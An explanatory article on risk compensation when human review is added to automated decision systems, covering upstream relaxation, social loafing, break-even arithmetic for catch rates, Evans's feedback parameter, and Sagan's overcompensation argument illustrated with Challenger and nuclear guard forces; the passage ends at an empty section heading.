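# Risk compensation when human review is added to automated systems

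## What does it mean to relax because someone else will check?

Risk compensation is a change in behaviour that offsets some of the safety expected from a protective measure. The best-known disputes about it concern drivers, who may go faster in a safer car. The same question arises when an organisation adds a check on work somebody has already done. Many organisations now have a person check an automated system's output for mistakes. The people who build the system, run it or review its output first usually know about this later check, and they may take less care as a result.

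A hypothetical public agency decides applications for a housing benefit. A developer builds software that reads each application and recommends approval or refusal. An operator at the agency runs the software, loading the applicants' records and choosing the score below which it recommends refusal. A caseworker, the first-line reviewer, accepts or changes each recommendation. After some embarrassing mistakes, the agency adds a second reviewer, who looks at every decision before the letter goes out.

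An *upstream worker* is anyone who finishes their work before a given check. The developer, the operator and the first-line reviewer are all upstream of the second reviewer. A *later check* is a review or safety system that acts after the upstream worker and can stop an error from doing harm. Both terms are relative, so the first-line reviewer is also a later check for the operator. A later check can be a person or a *last-line safety system*, meaning an alarm or automatic device that should act only after normal controls have failed.

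Suppose the agency decides 1,000 applications a month, and 20 of the decisions are still wrong when the first-line reviewer passes them on. If the second reviewer finds and corrects 12 of the 20, the *catch rate* (the share of upstream errors that the later check finds and stops) is 60%. The other eight are *escaped errors*, which got past both the upstream workers and the later check. The agency expected a gain of 12 fewer wrong decisions a month. If people change their behaviour and the real gain shrinks to six, the *offset* (the share of the expected gain lost to that change) is one half.

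*Upstream relaxation* is risk compensation by an upstream worker who takes less care because a later check exists. A first-line reviewer who grows careless because of a heavier caseload has not relaxed in this sense, even if the second reviewer started work in the same month.

### Why agencies add human review

Agencies want the consistency of software without its errors and rigidity. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and found that human review serves as quality control and is often what makes an automated system acceptable at all. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition in certain cases only if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review".

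*Human redundancy* means assigning two or more people to the same check, at the same time or one after the other. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of an inspector who identifies a suspect component 70% of the time. An equally skilled colleague working independently would catch 70% of what the first inspector missed, so together they would identify 91%. Real pairs are seldom fully independent, because each person usually knows that someone else does the same task. A *blinded check* removes one source of dependence by hiding the first person's result from the second, but it does not remove the knowledge that someone else is also checking.

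*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Its least demanding form is taking over when the system fails. Detecting the system's errors is harder, and the hardest form is a partnership in which human and machine do better together than either does alone. The second reviewer at the benefits agency is there to detect errors.

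This idea is broader than Green's, which covers only human judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. Gaube and colleagues also count longer-term work, such as a system designer watching for a gradual loss of accuracy. They treat "user" and "overseer" as roles, and one person may fill both. An overseer can therefore be an upstream worker too. For example, the first-line reviewer oversees the software and is upstream of the second reviewer. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between the two overseers.

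The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The high-risk rules will apply in two stages, from December 2027 and August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The oversight provision, the European Commission's *Article 14*, is aimed in particular at risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. Developers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. For certain biometric systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

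Article 14 also says that overseers should remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It has no matching warning that developers or operators may rely too much on the overseer. Its focus on leftover risk makes sense only if their work is as good as it would be without one.

### Four changes that look alike from outside

An agency that adds a second reviewer and sees little improvement may suspect that its staff have relaxed. At least four changes could give that impression, and they need different remedies.

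Upstream relaxation would occur if the developer dropped a round of tests on applicants with irregular incomes because two people will read every decision anyway. To detect it, an investigator has to examine the work at handover, before the later check, and compare the same kind of work done by people who expect a check and people who do not. More errors at handover, or less effort, in the group that expects a check would point to upstream relaxation. The number of errors that finally reach applicants would not show whether it had occurred.

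*Social loafing* means putting less effort into a task done with others than into the same task done alone. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when they did it with others. Cymek describes a closer parallel from a simulated chemical plant, where people cross-checked automated decisions either alone or in pairs. Members of a pair worked at the same time, so neither was reviewing after the other. They still checked less than people working alone, and in one study so much less that the pair together did not check significantly more than one person. Loafing is strongest when an observer cannot tell who contributed what, so one useful test for it is to make each person's work identifiable and see whether effort recovers.

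The two ideas overlap when a first inspector eases off because a colleague will repeat the same inspection, and laboratory experiments have looked for this behavior. The developer who drops a test is a different case because the developer and the reviewer do different tasks.

A later checker may also trust the earlier work too much. In the experiment behind *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others believed they were working after an industrial robot, whose marks appeared on the boards. The robot marked every defect for the first three quarters of the session, then missed five in the last quarter. Students who followed the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, against 4.2 for students working alone. The experimenters had fixed the robot's marks in advance, so the presence of a human checker could not change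 the upstream error rate, and the whole loss arose at the later check. This suggests that the effect can be tested more generally by holding upstream errors constant, varying how reliable the earlier work appears, and measuring the catch rate.

The remaining possibility is that everyone is as careful as before, but the organisation takes on more or riskier work because it is better protected. The benefits agency might have used its software only for routine renewals, then extended it to disputed first-time claims once two reviewers were in place. The political scientist Scott Sagan calls this *overcompensation*. It would show up in the mix of cases. If harder cases have entered the system while the error rate on routine renewals has not changed, the agency has used up its safety margin by applying the software more widely, which can happen without any individual relaxing. Green makes a related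 argument about governments, that human oversight policies create a false sense of security and legitimise the use of flawed algorithms. His survey shows that the policies permit this, but it does not measure how many agencies adopted a riskier system because a reviewer was available.

### Deliberate savings and unnoticed lapses

Reviewers can become less careful in two ways. A first-line reviewer with 60 files to finish by the evening may deliberately skim the simple ones because a colleague will see them tomorrow. This may even be sensible if the reviewer uses the time saved on cases that the colleague is likely to get wrong. Or the reviewer may open every attachment, spend the usual time on each file and sincerely report working hard, but take in less of what is on the page.

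The circuit-board experiment hints at the latter. Students who followed the robot searched about as much of each board as students working alone, took about as long, and gave similar ratings of their own effort and sense of responsibility, but they found fewer of the missed defects. *Lean back or lean in?* explains this as a kind of looking without seeing, which earlier researchers had reported in pilots who scanned a cockpit display and failed to notice that the active flight mode was wrong for the situation. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure attention directly, and the difference rests on five defects. The experiment also studied people doing the later check, so it does not show whether upstream workers lapse in the same way when the check that reassures them has yet to happen.

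Cymek notes that research has not settled whether social loafing is conscious. Researchers could investigate by comparing measured effort with self-reported effort. If both fall, people probably reduced their effort deliberately. If only measured effort falls, they may not have noticed the change, or may not want to admit it. Making people aware of the problem could help if they hadn't noticed it. If they chose to do less, they already know, and the organisation would need to find out why the choice seemed reasonable and perhaps rearrange the checks.

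Unnoticed relaxation is harder to study than the kind people are aware of, because time sheets, click counts and questionnaires can all look normal while errors increase.

### What "no net benefit" leaves open

Several studies have found that a second check adds little or nothing, but these results rarely show that the first person relaxed.

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, covering aviation, chemical manufacturing, and laboratory tasks such as proofreading. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the studies. This is striking for such a common safety measure, but nine studies of mostly fair quality are thin evidence for a general rule. The studies also tested pairs, and when two people monitor the same autopilot at the same time,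 there is no earlier worker who could have relaxed because someone else would check.

Even when one person clearly works before the other, the same error total can have different causes. Suppose that 20 wrong decisions a month still reach the benefits agency's applicants after the second reviewer arrives, the same number as before. The second reviewer might sign everything and catch nothing. The upstream workers might have relaxed, so that the second reviewer now receives 50 wrong decisions a month, catches 60% of them and lets 20 through. Or the second reviewer might correct some wrong decisions and change an equal number of right ones to wrong; Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can itself introduce errors. The upstream workers relaxed only in the second case, where the second reviewer's own record would look excellent, with 30 mistakes caught every month.

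Double-checking medicines in hospitals may be an example of a later check that was weak from the start. Many hospitals require nurses to have a colleague check a medicine before they give it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations in which nurses did more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Usually the first nurse's information or behaviour had primed the second, and these primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors. A colleague who hears "can you check this is 5 mg?" is likely to see 5 mg, which is enough to explain a low catch rate however careful the first nurse was.

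The two kinds of failure can also occur together. The consultancy Human Reliability's *Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks* describes a pattern in which the first checker relies on the second to be thorough, the second assumes the first already was, and neither checks properly.

Removing a check does not resolve the ambiguity either. *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article on double-checking in hospitals, describes an evaluation of the removal of mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines. Over 40 months and 4,417 children, medication errors, length of stay and deaths in hospital did not increase. The article attributes the failure of double-checking to social loafing, which may be right. Nurses who had relied on one another may have become more careful once they were on their own. But the figures would look the same if the second nurse had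 never caught many errors. Telling these explanations apart would have required counting the errors in the first nurse's work before any colleague saw it, both while the rule was in force and after it ended.

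## How much relaxation would cancel the benefit of an added reviewer?

A second reviewer can still reduce errors when everyone upstream relaxes a little. The net effect depends on how far the upstream error rate rises and how many errors the reviewer catches.

Let u be the upstream error rate, the share of decisions that are wrong when they reach the second reviewer, and let c be the catch rate, the share of those errors the reviewer catches. If u stays the same, adding the reviewer lowers the share of all decisions that go out wrong from u to u(1 − c). The benefit therefore disappears only if the upstream error rate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − c).

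Suppose that 4% of the housing agency's decisions are wrong and the second reviewer catches 60% of them. If nobody relaxes, 1.6% of decisions are still wrong after review. To cancel the benefit, the error rate before review would have to reach 10%, two and a half times its old level. If the reviewer catches only 10% of errors, a rise from 4% to about 4.4% is enough.

| Catch rate | Wrong decisions sent out if nobody relaxes | Upstream error rate that cancels the benefit | Increase from 4% |
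|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 4.4% | 11% |
| 30% | 2.8% | 5.7% | 43% |
| 60% | 1.6% | 10% | 150% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 40% | 900% |

The benefit of a weak reviewer is thus the easiest to cancel, and the agency might not notice. With 1,000 decisions a month, an 11% increase in mistakes means about 44 instead of 40, and chance alone typically moves such a count by about six. A weak reviewer can also do harm if staff think the reviewer is strong. If staff let the error rate rise to 6% because they expect the reviewer to catch most mistakes, and the reviewer catches only 10%, then 5.4% of decisions go out wrong, compared with 4% without a reviewer.

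This arithmetic assumes that the reviewer never changes a correct decision to a wrong one. If a reviewer who catches 60% of errors also does this to one correct decision in 200, the break-even point drops from 10% to about 8.9%.

### Evans's feedback parameter

Leonard Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, proposed a simple formula for comparing what a safety measure achieves with what engineers expected from it:

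actual change = (1 + f) × expected change

The expected change is the change that would occur if nobody altered their behaviour, and the feedback parameter f represents the effect of changes in behaviour. If f is zero, the measure works as expected. If f is between −1 and 0, the measure helps less than expected, and the offset is f without its minus sign. At −1 the measure has no effect, and below −1 it does harm. If f is positive, the measure helps more than expected, as it might if a reviewer's presence made upstream workers more careful.

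Suppose the agency's upstream error rate rises from 4% to 6% after it adds the 60% reviewer. After review, 2.4% of decisions are still wrong. Errors have fallen by 40% instead of the expected 60%, so f is about −0.33 and the agency has lost a third of the expected gain. With the 10% reviewer, the same rise would give an f of −4.5. The staff relaxed equally in both cases, so f does not measure how much people relaxed.

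Evans preferred "human behavior feedback" to "risk compensation" because the older term suggests a narrower range of results and presumes a cause. His road-safety examples cover every range of f. He argued that researchers can find f only empirically, after a measure is in place, and usually with great difficulty. An added reviewer complicates this further, because f would also fall if the reviewer grew careless while everyone upstream worked as hard as before.

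### Why relaxing can be rational

A simple model shows why a sensible worker might relax, and by how much. The worker chooses an amount of effort e, and p(e) is the resulting upstream error rate. Each error that escapes costs the worker L, measured in units of effort. A reviewer stops a share c of errors, so the worker minimises

e + L(1 − c)p(e)

The worker adds effort until the burden of a little more would equal the loss it prevents. A better reviewer lowers the expected loss from each mistake, so the worker stops sooner, by an amount that depends on the shape of p(e).

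Suppose first that p(e) = p₀·exp(−e), where p₀ is the error rate with no effort. Each unit of effort then removes about 63% of the remaining errors. As long as the worker still makes some effort, their best choice keeps the escaped error rate at 1/L, whatever the catch rate. If p₀ is 20% and L is 25, a worker with no reviewer chooses 1.6 units of effort and gets 4% of decisions wrong. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors, the worker cuts effort to 0.7 units and the upstream error rate rises to 10%, so 4% of decisions still go out wrong and the offset is complete. At a catch rate of 80%, the worker's effort reaches zero, and any further increase in the catch rate reduces escaped errors. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors would bring them down to 2%.

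Now suppose that p(e) = p₀/(1 + e). As the worker reduces effort, each remaining unit of effort removes a larger proportion of the errors, so the worker stops reducing it sooner. The number of errors that escape is then proportional to the square root of 1 − c. A reviewer who catches 75% of errors halves the number that escape, whereas without relaxation the number would fall to a quarter.

Hause showed in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations* (2006) that, in a model of this kind, the coefficient of diminishing returns determines the marginal offset, the share of a small improvement that people take back. This offset equals (p′)²/(p·p″), where p′ and p″ are the first and second derivatives of p. It is 1 for the exponential curve and ½ for the second curve.

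The coefficient can also exceed 1 if a worker could remove every error by finishing the job properly, as with a short checklist. With p(e) = p₀(1 − e)², the coefficient is 2, and adding a reviewer who catches half the errors doubles the number that escape, even though the worker is still behaving rationally.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, found a similar result for a person who checks AI drafts. If the chance of finding a defect follows an exponential curve and the person knows the AI's true error rate, they check less as the AI improves. The share of all drafts that go out with an undetected defect then stays the same until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. In Lijo's worked example, that share is about 0.85% whether the AI errs in 2% of drafts or 30%. The share does not stay constant if the detection curve has a different shape.

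Lijo also tested the model on AI reviewers, which could look up figures in company filings at a stated cost. When told the true error rate, they checked more as it rose, but 96% of the reviews made either no lookups or all nine. When the reviewers believed that 3% of drafts were wrong and the true rate was 30%, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when they knew the true rate. These results provide little direct evidence about people, but they show that a reviewer who underestimates the error rate can miss many errors.

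### What the effort model leaves out

The effort model is an illustration that rests on strong assumptions. In the model, the worker knows the catch rate, adjusts effort smoothly, and faces consequences only for errors the reviewer misses. All errors are equally serious and equally easy to catch, and the catch rate does not depend on how many errors reach the reviewer.

Evans found it implausible that drivers who take their time walking to their cars then weigh seconds saved against the risk of death. But he accepted that an employer who pays a driver by the hour can easily put a value on time. A first-line reviewer with 60 files to finish is closer to that case.

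Some employers may make the assumption about escaped errors true by rewarding an analyst whenever the final decision is right. Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, modelled an analyst whose report later reviewers can overturn. If reviewers repair 60% of mistakes without spoiling correct reports, this reward leaves the analyst with only 40% of the original incentive to take care. Rewarding agreement between the first report and the final decision would preserve 60%. In the model, agreement is the better basis for a reward once review repairs at least half of the mistakes.

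Caught errors can also hurt the person who made them. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction: Evidence from Centre Court* (2024) describes correction as a possible safety net, but also notes that workers may avoid decisions that are likely to be overturned if reversals are disruptive or have consequences. In the exponential example, if a caught error is a quarter as bad for the worker as an escaped one, the upstream error rate rises to 7.3% instead of 10%, and 2.9% of decisions go out wrong. If both are equally bad, the worker has no reason to relax. If being caught is worse, the worker takes more care than before and f is positive.

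Even a complete offset can leave some benefit. The worker in the exponential example saves 0.9 units of effort, which the agency may be able to use elsewhere. *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (Hoy and Polborn, 2014) gives an example in which a better treatment reduces the harm from a disease from 10 units to 9. People take less care and their risk of illness rises from 20% to 30%, but their total burden from illness and precautions falls from 7 to 6.75. In another example, each person's risk depends mostly on how careful others are, and the total burden rises from 1.45 to 1.535. The agency's applicants are even more exposed, because they bear the harm from wrong decisions and save no effort when staff relax.

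Relaxation also leaves the agency more vulnerable when the reviewer is absent. If the upstream error rate has risen to 10%, 10% of the decisions issued on those days are wrong, compared with 4% before the agency hired the reviewer. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes a related effect on skill. In its model, a more precise checker makes human expertise less valuable while the checker is working, so the organisation invests less in that expertise and may detect fewer errors when the checker fails.

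### When extra errors overload the reviewer

The calculation so far assumes that the catch rate stays fixed as upstream errors increase. But correcting mistakes takes time, and a reviewer who has more to correct may read the remaining files less closely. Suppose the upstream error rate doubles from 4% to 8%. At a constant catch rate of 60%, 3.2% of decisions would go out wrong, which is still better than the original 4%. If the extra work reduces the catch rate to 45%, 4.4% would go out wrong, and the agency would be worse off than before it added the reviewer, even though upstream errors are still below the 10% break-even point.

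Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, modelled reviewers who share their time among many waiting tasks. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so reviewers check only drafts whose chance of error seems high enough. In one illustration, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens the queue and raises this threshold from about 11% to 33%. Reviewers now skip a draft with a 20% chance of error, which they would previously have checked. They do so as a sensible response to the longer queue, not because they have become complacent.

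There is some evidence that reviewers at software companies are overloaded. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. The number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes, grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Human review became thinner, but these figures don't show whether developers became less careful. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers attributed the heavier review burden to the volume of AI-assisted work and to its quality, including poor stewardship by code authors. Either could reduce the catch rate, but only the quality problems might involve developers relaxing before review.

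### When the error rate falls but total harm rises

An agency may also respond to an added reviewer by processing more cases. At 1,000 applications a month and a 4% error rate, it sends out 40 wrong decisions. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors reduces the rate to 1.6%. If the agency then uses the software for 3,000 applications a month, it sends out 48 wrong decisions, even though nobody has relaxed and the error rate is 60% lower. The break-even factor for volume is again 1/(1 − c), so the total returns to 40 at 2,500 applications. Sagan's overcompensation, covered in the next section, can involve this kind of increase in volume.

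Whether the growth is harmful overall depends on what would have happened to the extra 2,000 applications. If caseworkers used to decide them by hand and got 5% wrong, moving them to the software prevents more errors than it adds.

Counts and rates also moved in opposite directions at the company that He and colleagues studied. They estimated that by April 2026 AI use had raised the number of pull requests per developer 1.8-fold and the number of reverts, which undo earlier changes, 1.4-fold, so reverts per pull request fell. Reverts are only a rough measure of harm, since many defects never lead to one.

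Small changes can together cancel the reviewer's benefit even when none would do so alone. If the agency's upstream error rate rises from 4% to 5%, the catch rate falls from 60% to 50%, and the caseload grows from 1,000 to 1,600, the number of wrong decisions returns to 40 a month.

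## What did Scott Sagan mean by overcompensation?

Overcompensation means taking on more dangerous activity because added protection makes a system seem safer. Sagan thinks it is one of three ways backups, whether machines or people, can leave an organisation less safe than it expected to be.

### From nuclear weapons to nuclear guards

Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) used accidents and near-accidents with US nuclear weapons to test two theories about dangerous organisations. High reliability theorists had studied places such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, and thought that good design and management could keep accidents very rare. Sagan wrote that their view was "not a naive belief" in perfectly rational people (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). These theorists relied heavily on redundancy, which means having backups for important parts and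 people. Normal accident theorists, led by the sociologist Charles Perrow, replied that accidents are bound to happen in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) finds limitations in this debate, including a confusion of reliability with safety. The difference matters for backups because a component can work as intended and still contribute to an accident.

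The United States wanted nuclear weapons that would always work when ordered and would never explode by accident or without permission. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces the conclusion of Sagan's book, that the military managed this less well than people knew but better than they should have expected. Sagan blamed "the inherent limits of organizational safety", not incompetence. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, notes Sagan's finding that false signals from safety devices and backup systems had nearly triggered nuclear war. The book's summary of the normal accident theorists' case against redundancy already included the charge that redundancy encourages risk-taking.

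After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could backfire in three ways.

### Three ways redundancy can backfire

The engineering case for redundancy assumes that backups fail independently, as in Cymek's example of two inspectors who together identify 91% of suspect components. Sagan objects that backups may not be independent and that people may change their behaviour because a backup exists. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his objections at length.

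A *common-mode error* is a fault that makes all the components fail together. An extra aircraft engine helps if the others stop, but it could also explode and bring down the plane. Downer gives a deliberately extreme example in which each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, 1 in 10 of those failures destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can otherwise fly on a single engine. The chance of disaster is then about 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. Boeing used this kind of analysis, with very different probabilities, when it chose two engines for the 777. At a nuclear plant, the equivalent danger is a guard who secretly works for the attackers, and adding guards increases the chance that one of them does.

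*Social shirking* is Sagan's term for people or groups becoming less reliable because they believe others will take up the slack. It is close to social loafing. Sagan thinks safety engineers overlook it because their theory was developed for machines. Unlike engines, guards know how many colleagues are on duty and can ease off because of it. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economic model that cites Sagan, shows that free riding can make a system with more backups less reliable overall. Experiments on shared checking, covered later, test whether inspectors behave this way.

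Overcompensation could occur even if every guard were loyal and diligent. The guards would provide all the protection planners expected, but the plant's owner would then offset it by doing more dangerous work.

### The argument, step by step

In Sagan's account, most organisations face pressure both to produce and to stay safe. A new safeguard eases the pressure to be safe. People can then keep the whole reduction in risk or give up some of it to increase output. Sagan's examples of the second choice are driving faster, flying higher and producing more nuclear energy. If people do this, reliability will improve less than expected and may not improve at all.

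Overcompensation can occur only if whoever decides how much to produce knows about the safeguard, believes it works, and is free to respond. A reactor already running at its licensed maximum cannot increase its output in response to new guards, though its owner might apply to build another reactor.

Sagan's conclusion is also milder than the word "backfire" suggests. He writes that the expected gain could be "reduced or even eliminated". In Evans's notation, f would lie between 0 and −1, which means no net harm. Net harm can follow if people overestimate the safeguard, for example if staff think a weak reviewer is strong. Suppose managers think a backup has cut the risk of each operation to a tenth, so they run five times as many operations and expect the total risk to halve. If the backup has only halved the risk of each operation, the total risk rises to two and a half times its old level.

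As evidence that people respond this way, Sagan writes that laws requiring "baby-proof" caps on aspirin increased child poisonings because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. He gives no figure for the increase. A rise in poisonings would not by itself show that parents had changed their habits, since it could also come from more aspirin in the home or better reporting.

Even if the finding is right, it fits upstream relaxation better than overcompensation. Parents are supposed to put the bottle away, and the cap is a later safeguard in case a child finds it. On Sagan's account, parents took less care with the same bottle rather than starting to do something more ambitious with aspirin.

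Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives an example that falls between the two. If engineers add a second limit detector to a machine, operators become willing to run past the first limit because they expect the backup to catch any problem. They push the machine harder, which is overcompensation, and they also stop respecting the first limit. Norman gives this as an illustration and cites no measurements. He also repeats the claim that drivers with seat belts go faster, which researchers have disputed for decades.

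### Was Challenger a case of overcompensation?

Sagan's most detailed example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Each joint in the shuttle's solid rocket boosters contained two O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping. The secondary ring was a backup in case gas burned through the primary one. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the unusual cold might stop the primary ring from sealing in time.

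Thiokol's four senior managers at first supported a delay. According to Sagan, all four changed their minds when an official from NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center reminded them of the secondary ring. One manager later recalled asking what would happen if the engineers were right about the primary, and concluding that "the secondary O-ring would seat". The cold had stiffened both rings. Hot gas escaped through the joint and penetrated the external fuel tank.

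Sagan prefers this explanation to two better-known ones. A theme of the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission, was that officials stretched the safety rules under pressure to launch. Sagan objects that they openly discussed the cold that night, as the rules required. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to accept risky operations unless somebody could prove them extremely unsafe, and that the managers followed those rules in good faith. Sagan replies that this does not explain why the managers were content to follow the rules. Nobody demanded time to gather more data or pressed hard for a delay until the afternoon, when the weather should have been warmer. He thinks they were calm because they trusted the backup.

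The managers changed their position after an official mentioned the secondary ring, which is good evidence that the ring influenced their decision. It is not conclusive, because the official worked for the agency that was buying the boosters, and the managers may have been responding to pressure from a customer as well as to the argument.

Calling the decision compensation also requires showing that NASA would have been more cautious with a single ring. That is plausible, but the boosters had flown with two rings from the start, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Downer distinguishes overcompensation, in which people act less cautiously because they have a backup, from overconfidence, in which designers see less need for testing or other precautions. He places Challenger under overconfidence. NASA had long known that the O-rings were troublesome, but no failure had ever breached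 both.

Downer's other example of overconfidence is a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines in a cloud of volcanic ash in 1982. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. Airlines had left out a precaution because they trusted the spare engines, and this resembles upstream relaxation by a whole industry.

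The belief in Challenger's backup was certainly wrong. NASA had stopped classifying the joint as redundant in its paperwork in December 1982, because the secondary ring might not hold once the joint flexed under pressure, yet many people went on treating the ring as a true backup. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argues that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, and distinguishes failures that spread from one component to another from failures with a common external cause. The cold at Challenger's launch was a common external cause.

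Such a mistake is easy to underestimate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the primary ring has a 1 in 100 chance of failing on a cold morning. If the secondary fails independently and just as rarely, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. If the same cold makes the secondary fail in half of the cases where the primary does, both will fail 1 time in 200, which is 50 times as often. The managers are equally willing to launch in both cases. Their behaviour would have been a reasonable use of a backup if the first figure had been true, but their false belief made it reckless. Challenger therefore supports Sagan's claim that trust in redundancy can contribute to a disaster, but it is weaker evidence that redundancy changed how much risk NASA was willing to accept.

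### Cases from nuclear weapons

The nuclear weapons cases fit the other two mechanisms better. *The Limits of Safety* describes how the US Air Force backed up its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, a story Geoff Forden retells in Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009). Headquarters feared that a Soviet strike on Thule would leave the country unable to detect a larger attack, so it kept a B-52 bomber circling above the base. If contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether the base had been destroyed or only its communications had failed. One of these bombers crashed about seven miles from the base. Had it hit the radar, the warning system and its backup would have failed together, and commanders might have concluded that a nuclear attack had begun. In this common-mode error, the danger came from the backup itself and did not depend on anyone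 relaxing or taking on extra work.

The Minot–Barksdale incident of August 2007 looks more like shirking. Air Force crews at Minot in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a B-52, which flew them to Barksdale in Louisiana. For about a day and a half, nobody realised the warheads were missing. Several groups were supposed to check what the missiles carried in storage, during loading and before take-off, but they skipped the checks or did them incompletely.

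One would expect that pattern if each group trusted the others, but also if standards had slipped for everyone, regardless of who else was checking. And if a later crew assumed that the storage crew had done its job, that was a later checker trusting earlier work, not an earlier group relaxing because others would check after it. The incident would fit overcompensation if, for example, the Air Force had stored live and dummy missiles together because it trusted its crews to tell them apart, but a list of skipped checks is not enough to establish that.

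Norman suggests another explanation for such lapses, which he calls the dedicated worker problem. Conscientious people bypass safety measures that get in the way of their work, for instance by propping open a locked door. They may not feel any safer because of the measure, and may not expect anyone else to make up for the lapse.

Norman attributes the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft to shirking. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews, but the craft apparently flew with switches installed upside down. He suspects that having so many reviewers made each one less thorough, and that fewer would have had a better chance of finding the fault. This is possible, but one missed fault is not enough evidence for it. The reviewers may all have worked from the same wrong drawing, in which case a group of ten would also have missed the fault.

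### How many guards are too many?

The most direct reply to Sagan's paper appeared in the same issue of the journal. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that planners should not assume guards have no effect on one another. He then showed how much Sagan's account of shirking depends on one assumption.

In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, the effectiveness of each guard, and of the whole force, falls to zero. Bunn multiplied instead of subtracting, so that each added guard reduces the others to 85% of their previous effectiveness. He also tried 95%. In a fourth version, a lone guard is only 10% effective, and each added guard makes everyone 1.2 times as effective until the force reaches about ten guards.

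If e is the effectiveness of each guard and n is the number of guards, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. The four assumptions then give these results:

| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Start at 10%, multiply by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
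| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

The collapse disappears when the model uses the 0.85 multiplier instead of subtraction. Extra guards eventually do some harm, but a force of ten is still about 85% effective. Bunn finds multiplication more plausible because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently do not think a handful of guards is the limit.

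He adds that no public data establish the true curve, which may differ between facilities and cultures. Institutional Investor's *fail safe operations failing to be safe* presents the 75% and the 15% as research findings about witnesses who call the police, but Bunn treats the strengths in Sagan's figures as assumptions.

Bunn also gives reasons why extra guards might improve one another's performance. Guards at some US nuclear plants had told a watchdog group that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues, they might fight. A larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks, and a single traitor matters less among 20 guards than among five.

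But he also lists causes of poor performance other than guards relaxing. A plant that expands its guard force in a hurry may overwork its existing guards, cut background checks and training, or hold down pay. Bunn cites some evidence that all of this happened at US plants after 2001. Worse performance per guard at those plants would therefore not by itself show that guards were shirking.

He proposes collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a facility. The data would help measure how force size affects a fight, but would be less useful for detecting shirking, because the guards know when a test is taking place and are likely to be at their most alert.

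Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, went further and judged that redundancy, as Sagan discusses it, has little relevance to nuclear security. A second engine can do the whole job of the first, but a single guard may be unable to repel an attack alone, so a second guard is not necessarily a backup. The objection is fair for guards who fight together. It is weaker against overcompensation, because a plant owner may feel safer with 20 guards than with 10 whether or not the extra 10 are redundant in the engineering sense.

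### A simulation of overcompensation

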